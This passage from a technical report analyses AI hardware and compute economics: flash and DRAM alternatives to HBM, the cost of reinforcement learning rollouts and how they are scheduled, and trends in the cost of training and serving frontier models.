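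Ma and Patterson therefore recommend HBF for data that rarely changes, such as weights or a large library of documents, and DRAM for the rest. Simulations from 2026 mostly support this advice, but their results depend heavily on what the flash replaces.

Flash saves the most when a model needs several GPUs only because its weights don't fit on one. In simulations by Son and colleagues, Llama 3 405B and Llama 4 Maverick each needed at least four GPUs with HBM4, but either could run on a single GPU whose memory was mostly flash. When flash replaced all the HBM on eight GPUs, each GPU could serve 1.7 to 5.3 times as many users at 10 tokens per second. With the slower flash that current technology allows, batches were often smaller than with HBM, and up to 95 percent of the flash capacity went unused. Oliveira and colleagues kept the HBM and put only the weights in flash, and needed a third as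 many GPUs to reach 20 tokens per second per user. They studied small servers, and say large services already make good use of the extra GPUs.

The results for KV caches conflict. *HBF Sucks?* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested HBF in place of the SSDs that store idle caches, without changing the software. Average response times were 2 to 5.5 times as long. The designs replaced half of the GPU's fast memory with flash, so fewer requests could run at once. In one design, an H100-class GPU went from 96 GB of HBM at 3 TB/s to 48 GB at 1.5 TB/s. Making the flash 3.75 times faster or slower changed response times by less than 1 percent. The software also wrote more to the flash than it read back, which wasted endurance and produced so much heat that the flash could not run at full speed.

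*Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that keeps all eight HBM stacks and adds eight stacks of flash. Running GLM-5.2 on 16 simulated B200s, it finished a set of agent sessions in 3,853 seconds, compared with 7,959 for the HBM-only system. With sessions five times as long, it took 85 percent less time because it could keep caches that the HBM-only system had to reload or recompute. In the shorter sessions, however, each user waited 220 milliseconds per token instead of 161. Yu and colleagues did not count the price of the extra stacks.

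They also found that software can solve much of the endurance problem. In a test with Qwen3-32B on one GPU, the estimated life of the flash was one year when the system took requests in order of arrival. It rose to 13.6 years when the system kept a tenth of its memory free and favored requests whose caches were already on the device. The 13.6-year estimate assumes cells that last 100,000 cycles. With denser cells that last 10,000, the flash would wear out in 1.4 years.

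An, Li and Du (2026), in *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?*, asked whether the savings would pay for the flash. In 98 of 468 comparisons, adding flash reduced the number of GPUs needed to reach a target speed. If a stack costs half as much as a GPU, 63 of those systems would still be cheaper, and if it costs as much as four GPUs, only 2 would be. One example is Muse Spark Open, Meta's model with 816 billion parameters, which needs 16 H200s to serve four users at the target speed. With flash it needs two H200s and eight stacks, which is cheaper if a stack costs less than

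(16 − 2) ÷ 8 = 1.75 GPUs

Four users is a tiny load for 16 GPUs, so such examples are weak evidence about large services. With 100 GPUs, flash never increased the throughput of chat services that met the target speed. It also saved no GPUs for agents that use tools. The savings also depend on the assumptions. When An and colleagues retested 14 of the cases in which flash saved GPUs, only 2 still showed savings under all nine variations. They assumed 16-bit weights throughout, and a 4-bit model would need fewer GPUs even without flash.

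Nobody can test these results on real hardware yet. Schilling (2026) reports in *Sandisk HBF* that Sandisk has finished designing its first HBF die and plans samples for 2027. Li and colleagues use a roadmap from KAIST, a South Korean university. It lists the first complete GPU designs in 2028, designs that combine HBF with HBM in 2030, and versions with room for more of both in 2032.

### Ordinary DRAM instead of HBM

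HBM is expensive and scarce, so some designers accept lower bandwidth to avoid it. Yuan and Long analyze the HTX-301, a decoding chip from the Taiwanese company Skymizer. It uses DDR5, the DRAM in ordinary servers, and an old 28-nanometer manufacturing process. Each chip has a bandwidth of 0.1 TB/s and does 3.7 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, or 36 operations per byte. A card with eight chips and 512 GB of memory can hold DeepSeek-R1 and would cost about $19,000. Running the model on H100s requires a server with eight of them, which costs about $350,000.

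Yuan and Long calculate the cost of output tokens from the purchase price, spread over two years of continuous use, plus electricity:

| System | Users | Tokens/s per user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip HTX-301 card | 1 | 16 | $20 |
| One server with 16 HTX-301 chips | 2 | 20 | $12 |
| Eight such servers | 16 | 20 | $12 |
| Eight H100s | 16 | 17 | $21 |
| Eight H100s | 100 | 6 | $9.41 |
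| 96 H100s | thousands | – | $0.26 |

The HTX-301's advantage in cost per token therefore applies to installations with about 2 to 16 users. Yuan and Long acknowledge that a large cluster produces tokens at about a fiftieth of the HTX-301's cost. They recommend the chip for companies and governments that want to run a large model on their own premises for a few people.

Skymizer's chief executive and a product director helped Yuan and Long with the card configurations and parts prices. The paper states no other interest in the product. The HTX-301 speeds are ratings, but the H100 speeds come from tests.

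Even at 16 users, the comparison may be too favorable to the HTX-301. With that many users, each decode step reads about 135 GB of DeepSeek-R1's weights, so at 17 steps per second the eight H100s use about 9 percent of their combined bandwidth. The HTX-301's rated speed implies that it uses about 36 percent of its own. If better software raised the H100s' bandwidth use to 30 percent, the figure Epoch AI fitted for Kimi, their tokens would cost about $6 per million, half as much as the HTX-301's.

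The costs also leave out prefill, which the HTX-301 is poorly suited to. A server with 16 of the chips would need at least 10 seconds to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens, so users with long prompts would also need a GPU. The chip's low purchase price is a better reason to buy it than its cost per token.

### If models stop generating one token at a time

A chip with little arithmetic capacity and plenty of memory suits a model that reads all its active weights for every token. Text diffusion models instead refine many tokens together over several passes.

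Suppose a dense diffusion model with 8-bit weights generates 256 tokens in 16 passes. It reads the weights 16 times, whereas generating the tokens one at a time would take 256 readings. But every pass calculates all 256 tokens, so the total arithmetic rises 16-fold. For a single user, an H100 has enough idle arithmetic capacity to do this extra work. Each pass needs 512 operations per byte of weights, and the H100 can do 591 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it would finish in about a sixteenth of the time. On an HTX-301, the arithmetic in each pass would take 14 times as long as reading the weights, so diffusion would take only about 12 percent less time than generating one token at a time.

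For operators with large batches, diffusion could instead make each token up to 16 times as expensive in this example, because their chips may have no idle arithmetic capacity. These operators would then want chips with more FLOP/s, whereas Ma and Patterson say chip makers should stop concentrating on FLOP/s. They acknowledge, however, that a move away from generating one token at a time could greatly simplify inference hardware, since extra arithmetic is relatively easy to provide.

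This risk is greatest for designs that save money or limit heat by cutting arithmetic capacity, such as the HTX-301 and slow processors stacked on memory. Their designers have to guess what models will look like years ahead, as Groq and Cerebras did before language models outgrew their SRAM. The risk is smaller for flash, which could still be useful for storing a diffusion model's weights, and for buyers of Nvidia's Groq racks, who also have GPUs that can run other kinds of models.

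## Why reinforcement learning depends on decoding speed

Decoding chips are usually designed to serve customers' requests, but developers also generate enormous amounts of text during reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and it has to write out every attempt one token at a time. Pretraining uses existing text and involves no decoding. NVIDIA (2026) notes in a post about reinforcement learning software that inference drives reinforcement learning. As developers do more of it, more of their training cost depends on memory bandwidth.

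### The reinforcement learning loop

*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the reinforcement learning loop at Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. The model first generates answers, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. Other programs then score them, for example by checking a math result. The trainer uses the scores to update the weights and sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next iteration begins.

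The most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several answers, or rollouts, to each prompt, typically 8 to 16, and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a right answer to a math problem scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 2 of 8 answers are right. The average is 0.25, so the update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, counts such uninformative rollouts as one of four main kinds of waste.

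In Qin and colleagues' test with Kimi K2, each iteration of reinforcement learning produced 6,400 answers averaging about 39,000 tokens, or about 250 million tokens in all. Generating them took 87 percent of the iteration, while training took 10 percent and sending out the new weights took 3 percent. For two smaller models, generation took 84 and 63 percent. *DORA* (2026) reports that generation takes 50 to 80 percent of the time, and *ReFlow* (2026) reports around 80 percent.

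### What a rollout token costs

In his lecture for Patel, Reiner Pope estimates that reinforcement learning takes 2 to 6 operations per active parameter for each rollout token. Generating the token takes 2, and the figure rises toward 6 if the developer also trains on every rollout. Pope then multiplies by an inefficiency factor, because decoding uses the chips less efficiently than training does. His rough guess is that decoding is 30 percent as efficient, which makes the factor about 3.3.

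The upper end of Pope's range is a little low if the trainer repeats the forward pass to get the intermediate results it needs. A token that the model both generates and learns from then takes 8 operations per active parameter, 2 for generation and 6 for training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 more if a separate reference model also processes the rollouts.

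Suppose updates run at 40 percent of peak FLOP/s and generation at 5 percent. In terms of the operations the chips could have done at peak speed, each token takes up:

updates: 6N ÷ 0.40 = 15N

generation: 2N ÷ 0.05 = 40N

In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the operations but about 73 percent of the chip time. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, on H100s at $2 per hour, a million rollout tokens would cost 72 cents to generate and 27 cents to train on. A rollout token therefore costs 3.7 times as much as a pretraining token, although it needs only a third more operations.

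Doubling a chip's FLOP/s without changing its memory would halve only the time for updates and cut the total time by 14 percent, while doubling its memory bandwidth instead would cut the total by 36 percent, because it would halve only the time for generation.

This assumes that arithmetic alone limits updates, that bandwidth alone limits generation, and that the model learns from every rollout. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

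| Generation speed, share of peak FLOP/s | Generation's share of chip time | Saving from twice the FLOP/s | Saving from twice the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 57% | 21% | 29% |
| 5% | 73% | 14% | 36% |
| 1% | 93% | 3% | 47% |
| 5%, with half the rollouts discarded | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| 5%, with half the generation time spent waiting for tools | 73% | 14% | 18% |

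Without discarded rollouts or waiting, extra bandwidth saves more than extra FLOP/s as long as generation runs below about 13 percent of peak.

The utilization figures in the example are plausible. Updates and generation together achieve 14.5 percent of peak, which is within the 5 to 20 percent that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning in their main text, but above the 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Qin and colleagues' measurements suggest that utilization during generation can be even lower than the example's 5 percent. If their updates ran at 40 percent of peak and used every rollout, the share of time spent on generation implies that it ran at about 1.5 percent of peak for Kimi K2 and 6.6 percent for Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that also processes images. For Kimi K2, doubling the FLOP/s would then save only 5 percent of the time.

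Operations take much longer during generation, so an operation count can understate the cost of reinforcement learning. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million if all of it is pretraining at 40 percent utilization. If 30 percent of the operations were reinforcement learning at the example's utilization, the run would cost about $214 million. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) recommends that researchers publish how they divide their operations as well as the total.

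### How developers divide their compute

Pope conjectures that developers spend about equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving the finished model. This is based on a rule of thumb that when spending more on one thing reduces the need for another, the total is often lowest where the two costs are about equal. Pope concedes that a split of half for serving and a quarter for each kind of training would be just as defensible.

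The available figures mostly separate research and development from serving. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference.

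Pope's conjecture concerns the final training of a model, but most research compute goes to experiments, so serving's one-third share does not support it. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of Anthropic's training budget, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion in 2025. Serving would then have cost three to seven times as much as the final runs, whereas an equal three-way split implies that it would cost half as much.

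There is less evidence on reinforcement learning's own share. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so all the gains over 18 months came from later stages of training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain it. Anthropic has published some figures on its research compute, but those in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) are broken down by purpose, such as safety, and not by stage of training.

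*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses experiments with small models to estimate the best share of operations to devote to reinforcement learning. The estimate rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. At the utilization in the worked example, 28 percent of the operations would take about 52 percent of the chip time. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so the trend may not extend to them.

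If reinforcement learning takes as much chip time as pretraining, generation takes about 36 percent of the whole run. Doubling the FLOP/s would then shorten the run by 32 percent, and doubling the bandwidth would shorten it by 18 percent. Doubling the bandwidth saves more time only when reinforcement learning takes more than about 69 percent of the chip time. A developer who buys one kind of chip for all of its training therefore still has good reason to care about FLOP/s.

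### Long rollouts and idle chips

No user is waiting to read a rollout, so developers should be able to use much larger batches than a chat service and keep the arithmetic units busy. Long answers make this difficult because every token adds to the KV cache. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that hard problems can take 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. Eight H100s running Qwen-2.5 72B have room for about 189 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, but only about 37 conversations of 41,000 tokens each.

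The amount of memory an answer will need is unknown in advance. If the system starts too few answers at once, memory goes unused while they are still short. If it starts too many, memory runs out, and the system has to discard some of the caches and recompute them later. Qin and colleagues counted 13,686 such interruptions during one iteration of Qwen2-VL-72B that generated 9,600 answers.

Answer lengths also vary, from a few hundred tokens to 96,000 in Qin and colleagues' data. At 60 tokens per second, an average Kimi K2 answer takes about 11 minutes, but one that reaches the limit of 98,304 tokens takes 27. Generating more answers in parallel on more chips doesn't make the longest one finish sooner.

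A synchronous system waits for all the answers before it updates the weights, so most of its hardware is nearly idle while the last answers finish. Reading the weights of Qwen-2.5 72B costs about 24 cents per million tokens when 100 sequences share each reading, but $12 when only two sequences are left. In two of Qin and colleagues' three workloads, the last 10 percent of answers to finish took up to half of the generation time.

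Answer length accounts for only part of the idle time. In the Qwen2-VL-72B iteration, the last 5 percent of answers to finish started, on average, only after 42 percent of the time had passed. Some groups of machines finished far earlier than others, and the average group was idle for 1,580 seconds, or 37 percent of the time. Better scheduling can recover much of this idle time on the same chips.

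Agents add another kind of delay. A model learning to write software may have to wait for a test suite to run, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tool use alongside long answers as a cause of idle time. More bandwidth speeds up the last few answers, since the chip is still reading weights for them, but it doesn't make the tests run faster.

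### Better scheduling with current weights

Qin and colleagues' system, Seer, keeps training synchronous and changes how the chips generate rollouts. It divides each answer into short pieces and can move the answer to a less busy machine between pieces. All the machines share a memory pool that holds the caches, so moving an answer does not require recomputing its cache.

Seer also generates one answer to each prompt early to estimate how long the others will be, since answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. It then starts the answers with the longest estimated lengths first. This achieved 96 percent of the throughput of a scheduler given every length in advance.

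The third change is a form of speculative decoding in which Seer drafts tokens by finding similar passages in other answers to the same prompt. A separate draft model works poorly here because the main model's weights keep changing, so the draft model's guesses get worse unless someone retrains it. In a simulation, each pass of the main model produced an average of 1.70 tokens when the drafts came only from the answer's own text, and 2.53 when they could also draw on 15 other answers. Near the end of an iteration, when few answers are still being generated and the arithmetic units are mostly idle, Seer can check longer drafts.

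Qin and colleagues tested Seer on up to 256 H800 GPUs. The last row of the table combines the speed-up in generation with each model's time shares:

| | Moonlight | Qwen2-VL-72B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 32 GB | 146 GB | 1 TB |
| GPUs | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| Average answer, tokens | 22,386 | 7,615 | 38,959 |
| Generation speed-up from scheduling | 1.47× | 1.56× | 1.27× |
| With speculative decoding as well | 1.90× | 2.04× | 1.53× |
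| Implied speed-up of the whole iteration | 1.7× | 1.5× | 1.4× |

All of these gains came from software. Speculative decoding partly substitutes for bandwidth, while the scheduling changes mostly reduce idle time and recomputation.

Other systems postpone the slowest answers. *DARTS* (2026) describes RollPacker, which starts more prompts than it needs, trains on the ones that finish first, and regenerates the unfinished ones later in separate batches. Partial rollout also starts extra answers but keeps the unfinished text and continues it in the next iteration, so part of each long answer comes from older weights. *DARTS* calls the amount of outdated text negligible. Qin and colleagues are more concerned, because partial rollout trained on far fewer long answers in their comparison. Seer also generated tokens 43 percent faster, partly because partial rollout's extra answers worsened the memory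 shortage.

### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by generating new answers while the trainer updates the model on finished ones. The weights may therefore have changed several times between when the model generates an answer and when the trainer uses it.

AReaL, from 2025, was an early system of this kind for language models. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) describes AReaL as completely separating generation from training and adjusting the learning method for the age of each rollout. *Relax* (2026) cites a training speed-up of up to 2.77 times.

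*PipelineRL* (2025) goes further and gives the generators new weights in the middle of an answer. The latest tokens then come from nearly current weights, even if the answer began many updates ago. The KV cache for the earlier tokens still comes from the old weights, and recomputing it after each update would fix this but lower the throughput. The advantage of PipelineRL shrinks if a developer has very few chips, since these are busy anyway. It also shrinks with very many chips, because the time to generate one answer and the wait for tools then limit the training speed.

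Outdated rollouts are a problem because the standard methods assume that the current model wrote the answers. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's effect on the update by

probability under the current weights ÷ probability when the model generated it

If the older weights gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current ones give it 0.25, the token counts 1.25 times as much in the update. This correction becomes erratic when the two sets of weights differ a lot, because a few tokens can then dominate the update.

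Researchers still disagree about how much delay is safe. In late 2025, Qin and colleagues wrote that many practitioners preferred synchronous training for its stability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL worked equally well with limits of 4 and 8 on how outdated the rollouts could be, and that it reached a higher final performance than a method that alternated between generating a large batch and training on it. *ReFlow* argues that a small delay cannot hide the time the longest rollouts take, while a large one makes training unstable.

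Developers now tend to favor asynchronous training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek keeps a fixed number of answers in progress and, once enough have finished, interrupts the rest to update the model. An earlier version started a new prompt only when a whole GRPO group was complete, so it often stalled while waiting for one long answer.

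Other systems from 2026 are designed to limit the damage from outdated rollouts. *DORA* keeps several versions of the weights available for generation at once. *RollVerify* (2026) checks partly generated answers and repairs them before the trainer uses them.

### Rounding differences and low-precision generation

The trainer and the generator can compute different probabilities for the same token even when they have the same weights. They usually run different kernels, which add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can route a token to a different expert.

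*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates this kernel mismatch from the effect of outdated weights. Importance sampling can correct the effect of outdated weights, which changes smoothly, but kernel mismatch fluctuates and persists despite the correction. With matching kernels, training stayed stable for 20,000 updates. The method also worked in a tool-use test with rollouts 64 updates old, and it completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with the same kernels.

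Exact agreement reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's generation throughput by 8.7 percent. In the worked example, that would raise the total cost by about 7 percent, which is small compared with what asynchronous training saved in Shen and colleagues' test. Shen and colleagues include the method's developers, so results from other groups would strengthen the case for such long delays.

The mismatch also limits how much developers can speed up generation by lowering its precision. A developer could update the model in 16 bits but generate rollouts with 8-bit weights and caches. The generators would then read half as many bytes per token, which in the worked example saves 36 percent, the same as doubling the bandwidth. But rounding the weights to 8 bits changes the probabilities far more than a different order of addition does. Using 8 bits in the trainer as well would remove that difference but make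 the updates less precise.

### Separate chips for generation

A developer can run generation and training on the same chips or assign separate chips to each. DeepSeek alternates the two phases on the same chips, so it does not have to decide how many each phase needs. With separate groups, the worked example would need 40 generation chips for every 15 training chips. If new generation chips had twice the bandwidth, 20 would be enough. A developer who still used 40 would gain almost nothing, because the 15 training chips could not process the extra output.

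Separate groups can also contain different chips. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) adapts asynchronous training to clusters with several types of GPU. Based on the owner's costs for Nvidia's chips, the benefit would probably be modest. Rubin reads 24 percent more bytes per dollar than the GB200, but the GB200 does 21 percent more 16-bit operations per dollar. In the worked example, moving everything from GB200s to Rubin would save about 8 percent, while moving only the generation and keeping the updates on GB200s would save about 14 percent. With 8-bit or 4-bit updates, Rubin would be the better chip for both generation and updates.

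When the trainer and generators run on separate machines, they have to exchange weights after every update, and Kimi K2's weights take up 1 TB. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) avoids most of this traffic by training only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The smallest adapters are a few megabytes, so the trainer can send them to the generators through ordinary cloud storage. This makes it practical to rent generators wherever they are cheap, although a small adapter can't change a model as much as full training can.

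Scheduling can save more than a new chip generation. Google Cloud has released software that lets several reinforcement learning jobs share chips, so one job can use them while another waits. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* that early tests raised the share of time the chips were in use from about 40 to 70 percent. The same work would then need 43 percent less chip time, while moving from GB200s to Rubin would save 8 percent in the worked example.

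Faster hardware matters most for the longest rollouts. With Epoch AI's fitted values for Kimi K2.6 and no speculative decoding, a GB200 rack can generate at most 127 tokens per second for one sequence, and a Rubin rack 161. An answer of 98,304 tokens would take about 13 minutes on the GB200 rack and 10 on the Rubin rack. Chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory could shorten that further. Seer reduced the time spent solely on the last 10 percent of answers by 72 to 94 percent without new hardware, mainly by starting the long ones earlier. But an iteration can't finish until the chips have generated its longest answer, so as scheduling improves, the remaining time depends more on decoding speed.

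## Whether cheaper hardware makes the largest models affordable

Better chips lower the cost of a given amount of computation, whether it is used for pretraining, reinforcement learning or serving customers. Frontier models can still become more expensive every year, because developers keep building models that need more computation.

### Three different costs

The cost of a fixed model is what a company pays to train or run one particular design, such as Kimi K2.6. The cost of a fixed capability is the lowest cost of any model that meets a given standard, for example 75 percent on a certain exam. The cost of the best model available is whatever the strongest system costs at the time. Recent estimates for the three look like this:

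| | Training cost | Serving price per token or task |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model | Falls by about a third a year | Changes little |
| A fixed capability | Falls about ninefold a year | Falls by 40 percent to 13-fold a year |
| The best model available | Rises about 3.5-fold a year | No clear trend |

The first training figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year. The second also includes Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms, and it is as uncertain as that estimate.

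The price of a given model has fallen much more slowly than the cost of computing. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a model that stayed on sale fell by about 7 percent a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the fall at 14 percent a year, but finds a rise of about 11 percent when models are weighted by use. Two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, started at promotional prices that their developers later raised. List prices leave out discounts, so large customers may have paid less.

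The price of a fixed capability falls mainly because new models do more for a similar price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell 13-fold per year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year at first but only 4.7-fold per year two years later, possibly because a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

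On a logarithmic scale, hardware's yearly gain of 49 percent accounts for about a sixth of the 13-fold fall.

Zhu estimates a far smaller fall in the price of a fixed capability, about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* puts the fall at about 70 percent. Both estimate how price varies with capability across all the models on sale, whereas Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets closer to the 13-fold fall. Zhu also found no fall between January and July 2026, though seven months of data leave a wide margin of error.

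Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make a task cheaper, since newer models may use more of them. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. But that part of the study uses token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it is a weak test.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

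### Ten times the parameters

If the training text grows in proportion to the active parameters, ten times the parameters take a hundred times the operations. If hardware gives 40 percent more operations per dollar each year, offsetting that increase takes

ln 100 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 14 years

At Epoch AI's newest rate of 49 percent a year, a hundredfold improvement takes 11.5 years. The confidence interval around that rate, 36 to 66 percent, gives a range of 9 to 15 years.

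A mixture of experts can grow more cheaply because its training cost depends on active parameters. The table shows several ways to make the total ten times as large:

| How the model grows | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Years at 40% | Years at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, or a mixture with the same share active | 10× | 10× | 100× | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Mixture with a smaller share active | 3.2× | 3.2× | 10× | 6.8 | 5.8 |
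| Mixture with no more active parameters, twice the text | 1× | 2× | 2× | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The growth of DeepSeek's models falls between the last two rows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.3 times as many active ones, and DeepSeek trained it on 2.2 times as much text. Training it therefore takes 2.9 times as many operations, an increase that hardware progress at 49 percent a year offsets in about 2.6 years. If the active parameters and the text had both grown 2.4-fold, offsetting the increase would have taken 4.4 years.

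Extra inactive parameters improve a model less than active ones do. In his lecture for Patel, Reiner Pope cited an older paper in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. Storing about 64 times as many expert weights therefore cut active parameters by a factor of about 3.5. Newer designs probably do better, but sparsity still requires more memory.

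### Training budgets

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold per year. These rates are consistent with computation per dollar improving 1.49-fold per year, since 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. On a logarithmic scale, better chips have offset about a quarter of the growth in computation, and developers have paid for the rest.

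At these rates, repeating the $140 million training run three years later would cost $42 million, but training a new frontier model at that point would cost about $6 billion.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to doubt that every leading developer is on this trend. GPT-4, trained by early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fivefold yearly growth from there gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ by early 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶, a twenty-fifth of that. Epoch AI's trend describes only the largest models, so the largest Claude models or those of other companies could still be close to it. But outsiders have to estimate the computation used in most of these runs, and Kaplan said their estimates for Anthropic had typically been too high.

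Developers have enough chips for much larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it could do 10²⁶ operations in two days and 2.5 × 10²⁷ in seven weeks.

Total spending on chips has grown about as fast as the cost of the largest runs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. These sums include spending on experiments and on serving customers, so they do not show how much any one model cost.

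Most of the added computing power has come from buying more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold per year. More efficient hardware therefore increased computing power only about 1.3-fold per year.

Budgets cannot grow this fast indefinitely. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to cover the difference, and Epoch AI does not expect financing to be the immediate limit. If budgets stopped growing, the largest runs could grow only as fast as operations get cheaper, which is about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

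### What size does to serving costs

In a large batch, the cost per token depends mostly on the active parameters and the size of the KV cache. The shortest possible delay between tokens depends on the total parameters, because the chips read nearly all the experts in every step. For a rack of 72 GB200s at peak speeds and with 4-bit weights:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Arithmetic on the weights, per million tokens | Time to read the weights once |
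|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.09 s | 0.9 ms |
| Hypothetical sparser model | 10 trillion | 32 billion | 0.09 s | 8.7 ms |
| Hypothetical model as sparse as Kimi | 10 trillion | 320 billion | 0.9 s | 8.7 ms |

The sparser model with 10 trillion parameters needs no more arithmetic per token than Kimi, but its weights take up memory that could otherwise hold caches. Suppose each conversation has a cache of 265 MB on both models. Once the weights are loaded, the rack has room for about 50,000 conversations with Kimi or 33,000 with the larger model. Reading the full memory takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets 42 tokens per second from either model, but a token from the larger model costs 1.5 times as much because the rack serves fewer conversations at once.

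That assumes enough users to fill the rack. With only 1,000 users on each, the larger model's tokens would cost about seven times as much as Kimi's, because far fewer people would share the cost of each reading of the weights. Very large models are therefore more economical for companies with a lot of traffic.

### The case that hardware sets the size

So far, better hardware appears to have produced savings that developers spend on larger models. Pope and Patel suggest that it also determines which model sizes are practical. Patel notes that GPT-4 reportedly had more than a trillion parameters in 2023, but significantly larger models only began to appear about three years later. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, while a Blackwell rack has more than 10 TB, enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters and its users' caches. Pope calls larger scale-up domains "a huge unlock"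 and says that the size of the domain limits a model's total parameters, while the cost of computation limits its active parameters.

Memory capacity alone would not have ruled out such models on older chips. Developers can split a model's layers between several servers and pass each token from one to the next, a technique called pipelining. Pope explains that this works even though the links between racks are about eight times slower than those inside them, because little data has to move between racks.

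Speed is the bigger obstacle on H100 servers. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 2.5 TB in a 4-bit format. In a pipeline of H100 servers, only one server at a time works on a given token, so the weights are read at a single server's memory bandwidth, 26.8 TB/s, however many servers there are. Each token therefore takes at least 93 milliseconds, which limits output to about 11 tokens per second. Speculative decoding might triple that to 32, still just below the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI treats as the minimum users will accept. A GB200 rack reads the same weights in 4.3 milliseconds.

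This result supports Pope's argument, and the H100s would do even worse at realistic bandwidth. Patel has invested in Pope's chip company, but the calculation uses only published specifications.

The evidence from actual models is less clear. Google's TPUs had large scale-up domains long before Nvidia's GPUs did, and Patel wonders whether this explains the early success of Gemini's pretraining. Pope, who used to work on TPUs, could not separate the effect of these larger domains from possible differences in model design and training data.

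If Pope is right, better hardware can raise the cost of the best model, because a company that could not sell a 5-trillion-parameter model running on H100s can sell one running on Blackwell racks, and so has a reason to pay to train it.

### Prices of the largest models

In February 2025, before these racks were common, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest model. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 for $2 and $8, described it as similar to or better than GPT-4.5 in many respects, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. It did so in July, less than five months after the model's launch.

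Large models in 2026 cost less than GPT-4.5 and carry a smaller premium over the cheaper models from the same company:

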